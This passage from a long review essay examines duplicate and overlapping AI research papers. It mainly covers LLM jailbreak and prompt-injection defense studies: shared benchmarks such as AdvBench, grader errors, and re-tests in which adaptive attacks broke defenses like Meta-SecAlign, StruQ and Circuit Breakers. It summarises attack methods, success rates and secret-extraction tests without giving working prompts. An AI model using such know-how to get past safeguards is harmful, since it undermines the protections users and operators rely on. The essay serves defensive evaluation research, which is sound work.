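The sample was small and unrepresentative. Sampling error alone gives the 24% figure a confidence interval of about 12% to 36%. Forty of the 50 documents came from one AI system, which looked up related papers before writing, though it was instructed not to copy them. The experts also chose which documents to assess. The first author, one of the 13 experts, had already found substantial overlap in six of ten examples from earlier studies.

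A peer reviewer of the study objected that it had no comparison group of human-written papers. Gupta and Pruthi responded by searching the reviews of 990 papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017, and found serious concerns about plagiarism for 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference. This comparison is weak because those reviewers weren't told to look for plagiarism. The study is good evidence that a model can repeat earlier ideas without credit, but it can't show how much more often models do so than people.

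Models seem less likely than people to arrive independently at ideas that other people are working on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let six models search papers from before 2026, then compared the models' research proposals, more than 90,000 in all, with papers that people published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as often as the papers matched one another.

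Proposals from the same model can still resemble each other closely. Zhong and colleagues divided each idea into five parts, such as the problem and the proposed approach, and gave more weight to parts that rarely match. When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote proposals on machine learning systems without an assigned topic, an average of 83% of each idea, by weight, matched a similar proposal from the model. For human papers, the average was 15%. The model's average fell to 47% when the researchers assigned topics and let it consult earlier proposals. Teams that ask the same model for an idea could therefore produce similar papers without reading each other's work.

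As with simultaneous discovery, such papers would still add evidence if each team ran its own experiments. The risk to readers is greater when the papers also share experiments or when a model has merely reworded someone's results.

### Are papers becoming more alike?

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, looked for similar passages in more than 26,000 papers from 2015 to 2025 in eight subjects, including machine learning. For each subject and year, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the previous five years. Keeping the comparison group at 3,000 prevented similarity from rising merely because there were more papers to match.

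Their software divided the papers into passages of 160 words or numbers and looked for pairs with nearly the same meaning. Matching passages also had to share at least six substantial words but no run of five words, so the software looked for similar content rather than copied sentences.

From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text matched earlier work. By 2025, the average had risen to 1.34%, mainly because more papers contained matching text. About a quarter of papers that year had at least one match. Only 5.3% of the matched pairs had a detectable citation from the later paper to the earlier one.

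Doron-Arad and Mossel found a similar trend in a second database and in a separate analysis of AI preprints. They also used language models to summarize the matched passages and judge whether each pair expressed the same scientific idea. The models identified 155 such pairs in the six years to 2020 and 459 in the next five.

These results don't measure duplicate publication. Doron-Arad and Mossel excluded pairs with a shared author and known versions of the same paper, which removes most of what the AAAI-26 organizers were looking for. Two papers can also explain the same background idea but report entirely different experiments. The sample came from the top of ranked search results, so it may not represent science as a whole. The researchers wanted to include cybersecurity but could not find enough papers for every year.

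Even so, the trend could make duplicates harder to spot. As unrelated papers become more alike, a suspicious resemblance stands out less.

### Is generative AI the cause?

Wagstaff and colleagues think generative AI has probably contributed to the growth in dual submissions. At AAAI-26, exact duplicates were less common than papers that described the same contribution in different words, and language models make rewording easy. This pattern is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because people reworded duplicates long before these models existed. Computer scientists were already writing about multiple submissions by 1999.

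Stronger evidence comes from medicine. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, examined papers based on NHANES, a large public survey of Americans' health. They called papers redundant if they tested for a link between the same two things, such as a diet score and kidney disease, in the same population. They found 12 such papers from 2022 and 198 from 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. If researchers had picked topics at random, doubling the number of papers would have produced about four times as many matching pairs, so growth in volume probably explains only part of the increase.

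Maupin and colleagues also tested whether AI could disguise a copy. They asked language models to rewrite three published papers and changed the numbers slightly, which took about two hours per paper. A leading plagiarism checker found no match with any single source above 5%, the level at which an editor might become suspicious. This shows that disguised copies can be produced quickly, but not that the 198 papers were made this way. The team also focused on topics they already associated with mass-produced papers, which probably raised the share they found.

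The same study gives an example of redundant papers being cited more than better evidence. Three NHANES papers reported that low vitamin D is associated with depression. A more thorough analysis found that the association disappeared after accounting for diet quality and access to food. The three papers had 30 citations between them, and the more thorough analysis had two.

AI could also increase overlap by helping researchers write more papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) followed 168,553 authors and used software to find each author's first paper with signs of LLM use. After that paper, authors on arXiv increased their output by 36.2% relative to authors who had not adopted LLMs. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) objects that output could appear to rise after the first flagged paper even if LLMs had no effect, because authors in a productive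 period post more papers and so give the software more chances to flag one. Simulations based on this idea produced similar increases. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the link against this objection, so the size of the effect remains in dispute.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that signs of LLM use grew fastest in computer science and were more common in crowded research areas and among authors who post preprints often. One would expect overlap in crowded areas and among frequent posters even without LLMs, because crowded areas have many people working on the same problems and frequent posters have more papers that could resemble one another.

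AI research was also growing quickly before LLMs became common writing tools. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That is 2.3 times as many papers and about 5.2 times as many possible pairs. If the chance that any two papers overlap had stayed the same, this growth alone would have produced about five times as many overlapping pairs. Doron-Arad and Mossel's method rules out growth in the number of papers as an explanation for their own result, but they found that similarity began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. LLMs therefore could not have started that trend, although they may have sped it up.

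Generative AI has probably made overlapping papers more common, mainly because it makes rewriting a paper easier. It is unknown how much of the overlap at AAAI-26 it caused, and finding out would require knowing how those papers were written.

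## Do papers on LLM attack defenses repeat one another?

Nobody seems to have published a count of duplicate or fragmented papers on LLM defenses like the one for AAAI-26. There is better evidence that many defense papers rely on the same attack lists, graders and models, so their results can share errors even when every team has run its own experiments.

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed threats to LLM systems and ways to reduce them. They searched four databases with overlapping contents, which returned 2,217 references, and removed 214 as duplicates. Most of the 214 were probably single papers that turned up more than once, rather than different papers that repeated one another.

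### A fast-growing literature

In the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers published more than 250,000 papers on LLMs, nearly 50,000 of them on safety, according to *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The safety figure may be too high, because database searches pick up many papers that mention a topic only in passing. The team's search for papers on hallucination, an LLM's tendency to make things up, returned about 37,100 results, most of them irrelevant, so they instead used four lists that researchers maintain by hand. These yielded 246 papers on jailbreaks, 33 on prompt injection and 103 on hallucination. The papers cover attacks as well as defenses but exclude benchmarks (standard tests) and surveys.

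Surveys cover only a small part of the research on defenses. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the papers cited in 21 surveys of AI security. Nineteen of the surveys cited defense papers, 29 on average and 68 at most.

There are also many literature reviews. Of the 237 papers that Moia and colleagues judged relevant after reading the full texts, 81 were reviews. That is about one review for every two papers that propose an attack or a defense, so the same defense can easily appear in several reviews. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap by calculating the corrected covered area.

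### The same harmful requests

To test a jailbreak defense, researchers need a list of requests that the model should refuse. The two dominant lists are AdvBench, which has 520 requests, and HarmBench, which comes with its own grader. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 papers have cited these two benchmarks or others derived from them. A paper can cite a benchmark without using it, so this figure is an upper limit on how many papers used them.

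In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 studies of jailbreak attacks, all highly cited or from leading conferences. Most used AdvBench and graded the replies by searching for stock refusal phrases. The team suspects that researchers stick with this combination so they can compare their results with earlier ones. That is a good reason, and it applies equally to defenses, since researchers can't show that their method beats a rival's without running both on the same test. But it is a mistake to treat ten such papers as ten separate confirmations.

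Using several benchmarks doesn't always help, because some are derived from others. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful requests, 18 of which come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests defenses on harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and SG-Bench, but Golchin and Wetter list SG-Bench among the derivatives of the other two.

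AdvBench also contains many near-duplicate requests. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of its requests and found that over 45% were nearly identical to at least one other, and over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, 16% at that threshold, compared with 3.5% in the matching sample of math problems.

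Near-copies make a test less precise than its size suggests. If attacks succeed on 10% of 520 independent requests, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 percentage points either way. If the list instead consisted of 260 pairs, and the two requests in each pair always gave the same result, the interval would extend 3.6 points. Adding attack methods doesn't fully solve this. The paper on few-shot demonstrations applies six jailbreaks to each AdvBench request, for 3,120 prompts in total, but these come from the same 520 requests.

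Some requests may also be poor tests of a jailbreak because models answer them without one. Huang and colleagues found that Mixtral, an open-weight model, did not refuse about 40% of the requests in AdvBench. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar problem with JailbreakBench, especially on older models, and suggests that developers' newer policies may permit some of the requests. A defense that only teaches the model to refuse such requests will lower the measured attack success rate but may do nothing against jailbreaks. This error would affect every paper that uses the same model and list of requests.

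### The same graders

Attack, defense and benchmark papers all use automatic graders, because people can't read thousands of replies for every experiment. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six popular graders with human judgments. JADES did best, and HarmBench's grader also did well.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* compares four graders and uses HarmBench's for its experiments because it offered the best balance of accuracy and efficiency. HarmBench's grader was 82% accurate in one comparison with human labels and 90% in another. If many teams make this sensible choice, their results will contain the same grading errors.

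Those errors can be large. *JailMeter* (2026), which promotes a rival grader, used its own set of labeled replies to test HarmBench's grading method. The method was 79.7% accurate and caught 80.8% of the successful attacks, but only 52.7% of the replies it marked as successes were correctly marked. These figures imply that it counted about 21% of the failed attacks as successes.

A grader with these error rates would make defenses look worse than they are. If a defense cut the true attack success rate from 60% to 10%, the grader would report a fall from about 57% to about 27%, because it would count some failed attacks as successes. Every paper using this grader would understate the benefit by about 40%, assuming the grader's error rates are the same with and without the defense. That may not hold if the defense changes the style of the replies. Papers that share a grader therefore share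 its errors, but those errors don't necessarily favor the defense.

### Shared tests for prompt injection

Prompt injection researchers also share tests, but there seems to be no count of how often. Nasr and colleagues found no common evaluation procedure among the 12 defenses they re-tested. For prompt injection, they used AgentDojo (the simulated agent tasks in the RAISED and SecOPD papers) and two other benchmarks, depending on the defense.

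*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing these defenses, finds that defenses that work on some benchmarks often fail on others. Five good results on AgentDojo, even from five different teams, are therefore weaker evidence than good results on five unrelated benchmarks.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2025) depends on earlier work in a less obvious way. It takes its attacks from two earlier works, and the existing defenses it tests are those that performed best in one of them. If a defense did well there partly because the attacks happened to suit it, a new test with some of the same attacks would probably repeat the result and look like a confirmation.

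### Too different to compare, too similar to count separately

Hong and colleagues complain that papers differ too much for a fair comparison, which seems to be the opposite problem from repetition. They say that researchers develop and evaluate most defenses "in isolation". If that were true of every defense, the papers would at least have few errors in common.

Papers on LLM attack defenses often share some parts of their tests and differ in others. Among the attack studies that Huang and colleagues examined, some used all of AdvBench and others used a subset of 50 requests. Many used a language model as grader, but not the same one. Two such papers can share the flaws of AdvBench even though their success rates can't be compared.

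*Benchmark of Benchmarks* found that even papers that name the same benchmark may not have run the same test. Chu and colleagues tried to run all 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination that met their criteria, allowing up to four hours for each. Two researchers tried each one separately, and the team counted the better result. Only 12 of the 31 (39%) ran without changes. Judging by the team's other percentages, about nine more ran after changes, three did not run, and seven had no code.

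The two researchers sometimes repaired the same code in different ways. Six benchmarks used commands that had changed in a new version of OpenAI's software library. One researcher rewrote the commands for the new version, while the other added code to translate the old ones. Both repairs worked, but neither would normally appear in a paper that used the benchmark. The team did not measure how much such repairs change the results.

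Chu and colleagues also asked why some benchmarks become popular. They measured popularity by citations per day, excluding self-citations. Popularity had a correlation of 0.71 with the h-index of the benchmark's most prominent author. The h-index is a score based on how often other papers cite a researcher's work. Benchmarks with runnable code also had more citations than those without accessible code, but popularity had no significant correlation with any measure of code quality or maintenance.

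Prominent people may design better tests, so these correlations don't show that researchers choose benchmarks because their authors are famous. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. But a test that is well known and easy to run tends to attract more users, whatever its flaws, and each new user makes it more useful for comparisons. This could concentrate the literature on a few tests without anyone intending it.

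### Common pitfalls and common errors

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., December 2025) is the broadest check of methods in this area. It defines nine pitfalls in security research with LLMs and looks for them in 72 papers from leading security and software conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper and found at least one pitfall in every one. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

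Only 38 of the 72 papers study the security or safety of LLMs themselves, and these cover attacks as well as defenses. The rest use LLMs for other work, such as finding bugs in software. The overall percentages therefore apply only roughly to papers on defenses.

Teams that fall into the same pitfall make the same error only if they also made the same choice. If two teams choose their prompts carelessly but independently, their errors may partly cancel when their results are combined.

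| Pitfall | Papers affected, including partly or probably | When several papers would share the error |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the model's version | 62 of 72 | Rarely, but missing details can hide what the papers share |
| Test questions in the model's training data | 47 of 72 | They use the same model and test |
| Conclusions about models the team did not test | 34 of 72 | They all test the same few models |
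| Unsuitable prompts, or one fixed prompt for all models | 23 of 72 | They copy the same prompt |
| Unchecked labels from a language model | 15 of 72 | They use the same grader |

Leaked test questions are probably the most serious of these for jailbreak research, because AdvBench has been public since 2023. If a developer trained a model to refuse AdvBench's requests, every team that tests that model on AdvBench will overestimate its safety. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leaks only for software that looks for security flaws in code. Adding 20% of the test data to the training data raised a standard accuracy score by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

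They also tested how much a model's version matters. They gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time against the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against the January 2024 version. If a team took its success rate without a defense from the January version and tested its defense on the November version, it could report a 71% reduction even if the defense did nothing. Many papers would have called both versions "GPT-3.5 Turbo".

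Compressing a model to save memory had even larger effects. Attacks on one copy of CodeLlama, a model for writing software, succeeded 18.2% of the time without compression and 69.5% with the strongest compression. But strong compression made one copy of Llama 2 slightly harder to attack. Readers who don't know the exact versions can't tell whether two papers studied effectively the same model.

### What happens when someone rebuilds published methods

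Such variation makes it unclear whether published success rates can be reproduced. There is no large study of this for defenses, but in *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks, 22 of them with access to the original code. The team then tested each attack with the original model, requests and grader where possible.

On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the originals'. The average difference was this small partly because gaps in opposite directions canceled out. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. The procedure also favored agreement, because the team reworked an attack if its success rate was more than 10 points below the published one, but not if it was too high.

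Five attacks succeeded 66.5% of the time on average when the agents had only the paper, and 86.3% when they also had the original code. The published average was 77.0%. A paper alone may therefore not contain enough detail for another team to repeat the experiment.

The team also ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench and the same grader throughout. Success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% for six of the attacks to 94% for another. A defense tested on that model against only those six would have no success rate to reduce, while one tested against the strongest attack would start from 94%. The published numbers are fairly reproducible under their original conditions, but that doesn't make results from different conditions comparable.

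In *Jailbreak Foundry*, an average of 82.5% of the code for each rebuilt attack is shared with the others. The shared code does routine jobs such as sending prompts to a model and recording the replies, so the figure shows that the experiments have a similar structure, not that the attacks repeat the same ideas.

### Old ideas under new names

There is some evidence that papers on jailbreak attacks repeat ideas. Moia and colleagues often found researchers giving different names to the same or very similar ways of writing a jailbreak, and they list "Same attack, different name" among the limitations of their review. They did not count these cases or check whether the papers also repeated experiments, so this is the impression of experienced readers rather than a measurement.

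Nobody seems to have studied whether the same defense gets published under different names, but this could easily happen with detectors. Three teams could each download a small language model, train it to tell known attacks from harmless text, and give it a new name. They might use different models and slightly different sets of attacks. A survey would then list three detectors, even though all three use the same general method.

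As with simultaneous discovery, these papers would add evidence if each team ran its own experiments. But if all three teams trained their defenses on the same public attacks and tested them on related ones, they could all miss the same weaknesses. Readers can't tell whether this happened from the names or from how similar the methods are.

### An openly connected series

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner co-wrote the papers on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, three training defenses against prompt injection. StruQ, from 2024, puts the user's instructions and outside text in separate parts of the input and trains the model to ignore instructions in the outside text. SecAlign, from later that year, trains the model to prefer a good answer to each attack over a bad one. Meta-SecAlign, from 2025, applies an improved version of this training to larger models and releases them for anyone to use.

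Readers can easily see that the three papers are connected, because the SecAlign paper cites StruQ and compares SecAlign with it, and the third paper is named after the second. Each paper addresses a new question and reports new experiments. By the three tests for papers from one project, they are a legitimate series rather than a fragmented publication.

The three studies in the series probably provide less evidence than three unrelated ones would, because they share authors, a central idea and similar kinds of attack. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, they would provide as much evidence as 2 independent studies. With a correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much as 1.5. These correlations are only illustrations.

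A series of three papers by the same team provides good evidence about which changes improve a method, because the team can keep other conditions similar. It is less useful for finding a weakness that the team has overlooked in all three. A test by outsiders is more useful for that than a fourth paper by the team, as Peng and colleagues' stronger attack on Meta-SecAlign suggests.

### How to measure the overlap

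Researchers could directly measure how much papers on LLM attack defenses repeat one another. They would need a representative sample of these papers, a way to link papers from the same study, a record of what separate studies share, and a test of whether stronger results appear more often.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) is a starting point for sampling papers. It covers a related field, defenses against hidden triggers that attackers plant in a model during training. It lists papers from nine leading conferences by year and tallies how they measured success. A study of duplication should also include workshop papers and preprints, because a second version of a project may never reach a leading conference.

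Comparing the papers in a random sample only with one another would miss most duplicates. A sample of 10% of the literature would include both papers from only about 1% of duplicate pairs. Reviewers should search the whole literature for duplicates of each sampled paper, which would find up to 19% of all pairs. They could also use the results to estimate how common duplicates are. If 15 of 300 sampled papers had a duplicate, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5% to 7.5%.

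To identify papers that report the same study, reviewers could look for matching authors, methods and dates, but matching results would be the best clue. Two papers that agree to the decimal point on dozens of success rates probably report the same experiment. Matching results for an undefended model or a rival defense are weaker evidence, because a team may openly copy those numbers from an earlier paper. Comparing code would help too, but only 44% of the 382 papers in Chu and colleagues' comparison group had a public repository.

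Two people should independently judge each pair of papers suspected of overlapping, then ask the authors about unclear cases. They should record how much the papers overlap and whether the later one discloses it, though neither fact shows intent.

**Recording shared components.** For each study, reviewers would note the requests, attacks, grader, model version, training data and authors. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has a formula that they could adapt. Its purpose is to avoid giving too much weight to near-duplicate jailbreaks. It breaks each jailbreak into components and measures how similar two of them are:

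overlap = components in both / components in either

For n equally weighted items, the effective number is n² divided by the sum of their overlaps, counting each pair twice and each item's overlap with itself as 1.

Here is how this could work for three invented papers:

| Paper | Requests or tasks | Grader | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AdvBench | HarmBench's | Llama |
| B | AdvBench | HarmBench's | Qwen |
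| C | AgentDojo | Its own | Qwen |

Papers A and B share two of four components, an overlap of 0.5. B and C share one of five, an overlap of 0.2, and A and C share none. The overlaps add up to 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4, so the effective number is 9/4.4, or about 2.0.

To work for papers, the formula would have to be changed to count components that they all share. It ignores components common to all the jailbreaks, which makes sense for telling jailbreaks apart, but with papers this would hide the worst problem. If every defense paper used AdvBench, AdvBench would drop out of the calculation, even though its flaws would affect every result.

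Papers that share components also don't necessarily share errors. A shared grader may matter far more than a shared model, or the reverse. Researchers could test this by running a set of defenses with several graders, models and lists of requests, and seeing which choices shift the results together. That would give an estimate of the correlation r for LLM defenses.

To test whether stronger results appear in more papers, reviewers would record each study's effect size and the number of papers that report it. They could then compare the average effect over all papers with the average over studies, as Tramèr and colleagues did for ondansetron. They should compare studies of similar age, because older studies have had more time to produce extra papers and may have tested defenses against weaker attacks.

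A sample of 300 studies might be too small to show whether repeated studies report different results from the rest. If 15 of them had a second paper, and results typically varied by 25 percentage points, the confidence interval for the difference between repeated and unrepeated studies would extend about 13 points either way. But even if the 15 repeated studies reported benefits 20 points larger than the rest, counting them twice would raise the average by only about 0.9 points. By comparison, the grading errors in *JailMeter*'s test would turn a true drop of 50 points into a measured drop of 30, and they could do so in every paper that used the grader.

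## Do published success rates hold up when others test the defenses again?

Most of the low attack success rates reported in papers on LLM defenses rise under strong attacks adapted to the defense. Some of the low rates reappear when another team repeats an easy test, so the original numbers were not necessarily wrong. The first teams measured resistance to existing attacks, but readers took the results as evidence that the defenses would also resist attackers who adapt to them.

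### Twelve defenses tested again

Nasr and colleagues ran the best-known re-test, on 12 defenses that rely on prompts, training, filters or information hidden from the attacker. Most of the 14 researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Meta-SecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the team reached 96%. Their attacks succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a training defense against jailbreaks. PIGuard, a filter, did best, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time. For DataSentinel, the team instead measured the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was above 80%.

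They tested eight of the 12 defenses on AgentDojo, giving the attacker up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios. Seven of the eight can be applied to any model, and the table shows their results on two models.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
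| Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack without any defense. A team that tested a useless defense on this model could therefore have reported a perfect score.

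The table also shows that some defenses failed less than others. On Gemini, PIGuard lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by 29 percentage points, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. On GPT-5 Mini, the prompting defense Spotlighting cut the adaptive attack rate from 75% to 47% without making the agent less useful, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defenses add no robustness. They expect that a bigger attack budget would close such gaps, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

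### Two academic re-tests

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on two agents. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense. On the agent built from Llama 3, attacks meant to directly harm the user succeeded 5% of the time on average before the attacker adapted and 87% afterward.

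The test was severe because the attacker had full access to the models, the defenses and their prompts, which outsiders rarely have with a commercial product. But it covered only two small models. Its 100 cases came from the team's own benchmark and combined 52 attacks with 16 user scenarios, so they were not independent. The team also built most of the defenses themselves from published ideas, so their results don't directly contradict particular published figures.

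A later test found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses and recorded the success rate of the most successful attack on each. On a small Qwen model, this rate averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 points. Meta-SecAlign, PIGuard and MELON looked strong in the static test, but adaptive attacks on such defenses succeeded up to 50% of the time.

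Even these gaps may be overstated. He and colleagues measured static attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. The team was also promoting a rival defense. Still, 50% is far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached against Meta-SecAlign. An adaptive attack's success rate depends on the model and the attacker's effort as well as on the defense.

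### Defenses outside the model

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses but deliberately left out one kind that was likely to hold. CaMeL and similar systems plan an agent's actions before it reads outside text, so planted instructions cannot change the plan. The team expected its attack to fail against them in most of its scenarios, and noted that such systems suit only some tasks.

Some evidence on defenses outside the model comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. In April 2026, the security company Swept AI published *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author from the University of Michigan. It tested whether an automated attacker could extract three secrets hidden in a model's instructions. The paper calls this prompt injection, although the attacker is the user. Four defenses that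 relied on the model to protect itself all failed within 277 rounds of ten attempts, as did a filter on the user's input. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts.

That zero shows that the filter reliably blocked replies containing exact text from the instructions, but not that no secret escaped. The grader counted a leak only when it found exact text from the same instructions, so the filter would have removed almost anything the grader could count. A reply that gave away a secret in altered form could have passed both, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The number of attempts is also unclear, because the paper describes six runs of 5,000, which makes 30,000.

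When the team combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but none leaked a complete secret by the paper's scoring. Defenses that failed individually may therefore work better together, although Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. On a small Qwen model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the rate was 2.6% under an adaptive attack. The evaluation comes from LaunchSafe, which bases its security products on defenses outside the model.

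An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is probably weak, and Narisetty and colleagues say this may explain their low figure. They tried only one design. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The team ran everything three times and got nearly identical averages, but each run used the same tasks and settings, with the model's randomness set to zero. The runs were therefore close to copies, and their agreement doesn't show that other tasks would give the same result.

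*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares several kinds of defense on new test cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense, 20% with MELON, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL, and 90% with PromptArmor. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

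Defenses outside the model should hold up better, because a fixed rule applies no matter what the attacker writes. The test results so far are consistent with this, but none of the tests were as demanding as those Nasr and colleagues ran on the other defenses.

### Weak tests or duplicate papers?

Duplicate papers did not cause the gap between published and re-tested rates. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96% because the re-test used a stronger attacker, and the first figure would have been just as low if only one paper had reported it. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's static attack on Meta-SecAlign themselves, they got 5%, close to the published figure.

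*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test for agents that read web pages, shows how much success rates depend on the attack when the models and tasks stay the same. On 1,024 tasks, the original attacks succeeded 0.5% to 4% of the time against seven models. When the attacker could revise each attack up to 64 times, the rates were 31% to 95%. The original attacks also ranked the models misleadingly. GPT-5.5 had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 5 against the original attacks (0.5% against 2.1%) but a much higher rate against the revised ones (65% against 31%). Newer models still differ widely. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Google's outside defenses switched off, withstood attack in 66% of scenarios, while six other models did so in only 1% to 10%.

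Part of the gap comes from the number of tries. If each try against GPT-5.5 had an independent 0.49% chance of success, at least one of 64 tries would succeed about 27% of the time, even if the attacker did not adapt. The same calculation gives 73% for Sonnet 5, more than twice the observed rate, so this method is only a rough guide. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that are not comparable. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* follows their advice and gives competing attacks of the same type equal numbers of tries.

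Duplication causes a different problem by making a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a team runs 500 static attacks on a defense and 2% succeed. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 3.2%. If five papers report this test and a reader counts them as five separate tests, the interval appears to shrink to about 1.5% to 2.5%. Suppose an adaptive attacker then succeeds 96% of the time. Removing the duplicates would have restored the wider interval, but the reader would still have badly underestimated the adaptive attacker's success rate.

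Weak tests are also common in research on defenses against hidden triggers in trained models. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* covers 183 papers on these defenses. Only about 58% of the defenses considered an adaptive attacker. (The introduction says "almost never", which does not fit the paper's own count.) More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small, simple images, and the newest of the five most common test attacks dates from 2021. In the team's experiments, many defenses that had worked on small images failed on ImageNet, a larger and more realistic collection. Most of this research concerns image models, so it is not evidence about LLMs.

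### How independent are the re-tests?

The studies that found failures overlap as well. Three members of Nasr's team also worked on the study by Kurakin and colleagues, which reused the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios for one comparison. Another member helped create AgentDojo and co-wrote *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which also uses it. The study by He and colleagues tested on AgentDojo too and took some of its attack settings from Nasr's team. If AgentDojo makes attacks unrealistically easy or hard, all these results share the error.

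Some of the testers had built defenses themselves. Nasr's team included an author of StruQ and the author of a guide to sandwiching, and both defenses failed, so there is no sign of favoritism in those tests. The team also included five of CaMeL's ten authors, and CaMeL was among the defenses the team did not test. They gave a sound technical reason for leaving it out, but a test of CaMeL by outsiders would be more convincing.

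The choice of defenses may also make the results look worse than they would across the whole field. Nasr and colleagues chose their defenses to cover a range of techniques, not at random. If they had drawn 12 at random and broken them all, one could say with 95% confidence that at least 78% of defenses were breakable, but that calculation requires a random sample. Some defenses that held may also be missing from the literature because of publication bias.

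Later papers can then make a few results look like many. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) bases its account of adaptive attacks mainly on the studies by Zhan and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues. It reports success rates above 90% against all twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, although Nasr and colleagues wrote "most" and the rate against PIGuard was 71%. The abstract by Narisetty and colleagues also omits "most", though their main text keeps it. Greenberg found similar changes in citations about muscle disease. The error here is small, but papers that repeat the 90% figure are all relying on one study.

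Outsiders also have trouble checking these studies. Kurakin and colleagues note that most teams don't release their attack code or models, because others could misuse them.

For three defenses, the evidence of failure doesn't come from Nasr's team alone. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% attack success against Circuit Breakers. According to Narisetty and colleagues, two other teams broke StruQ, with success rates of 80% or more in most of their tests. Adaptive attacks by He and colleagues also got past Meta-SecAlign, though less often and on the same benchmark.

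### What a single break can prove

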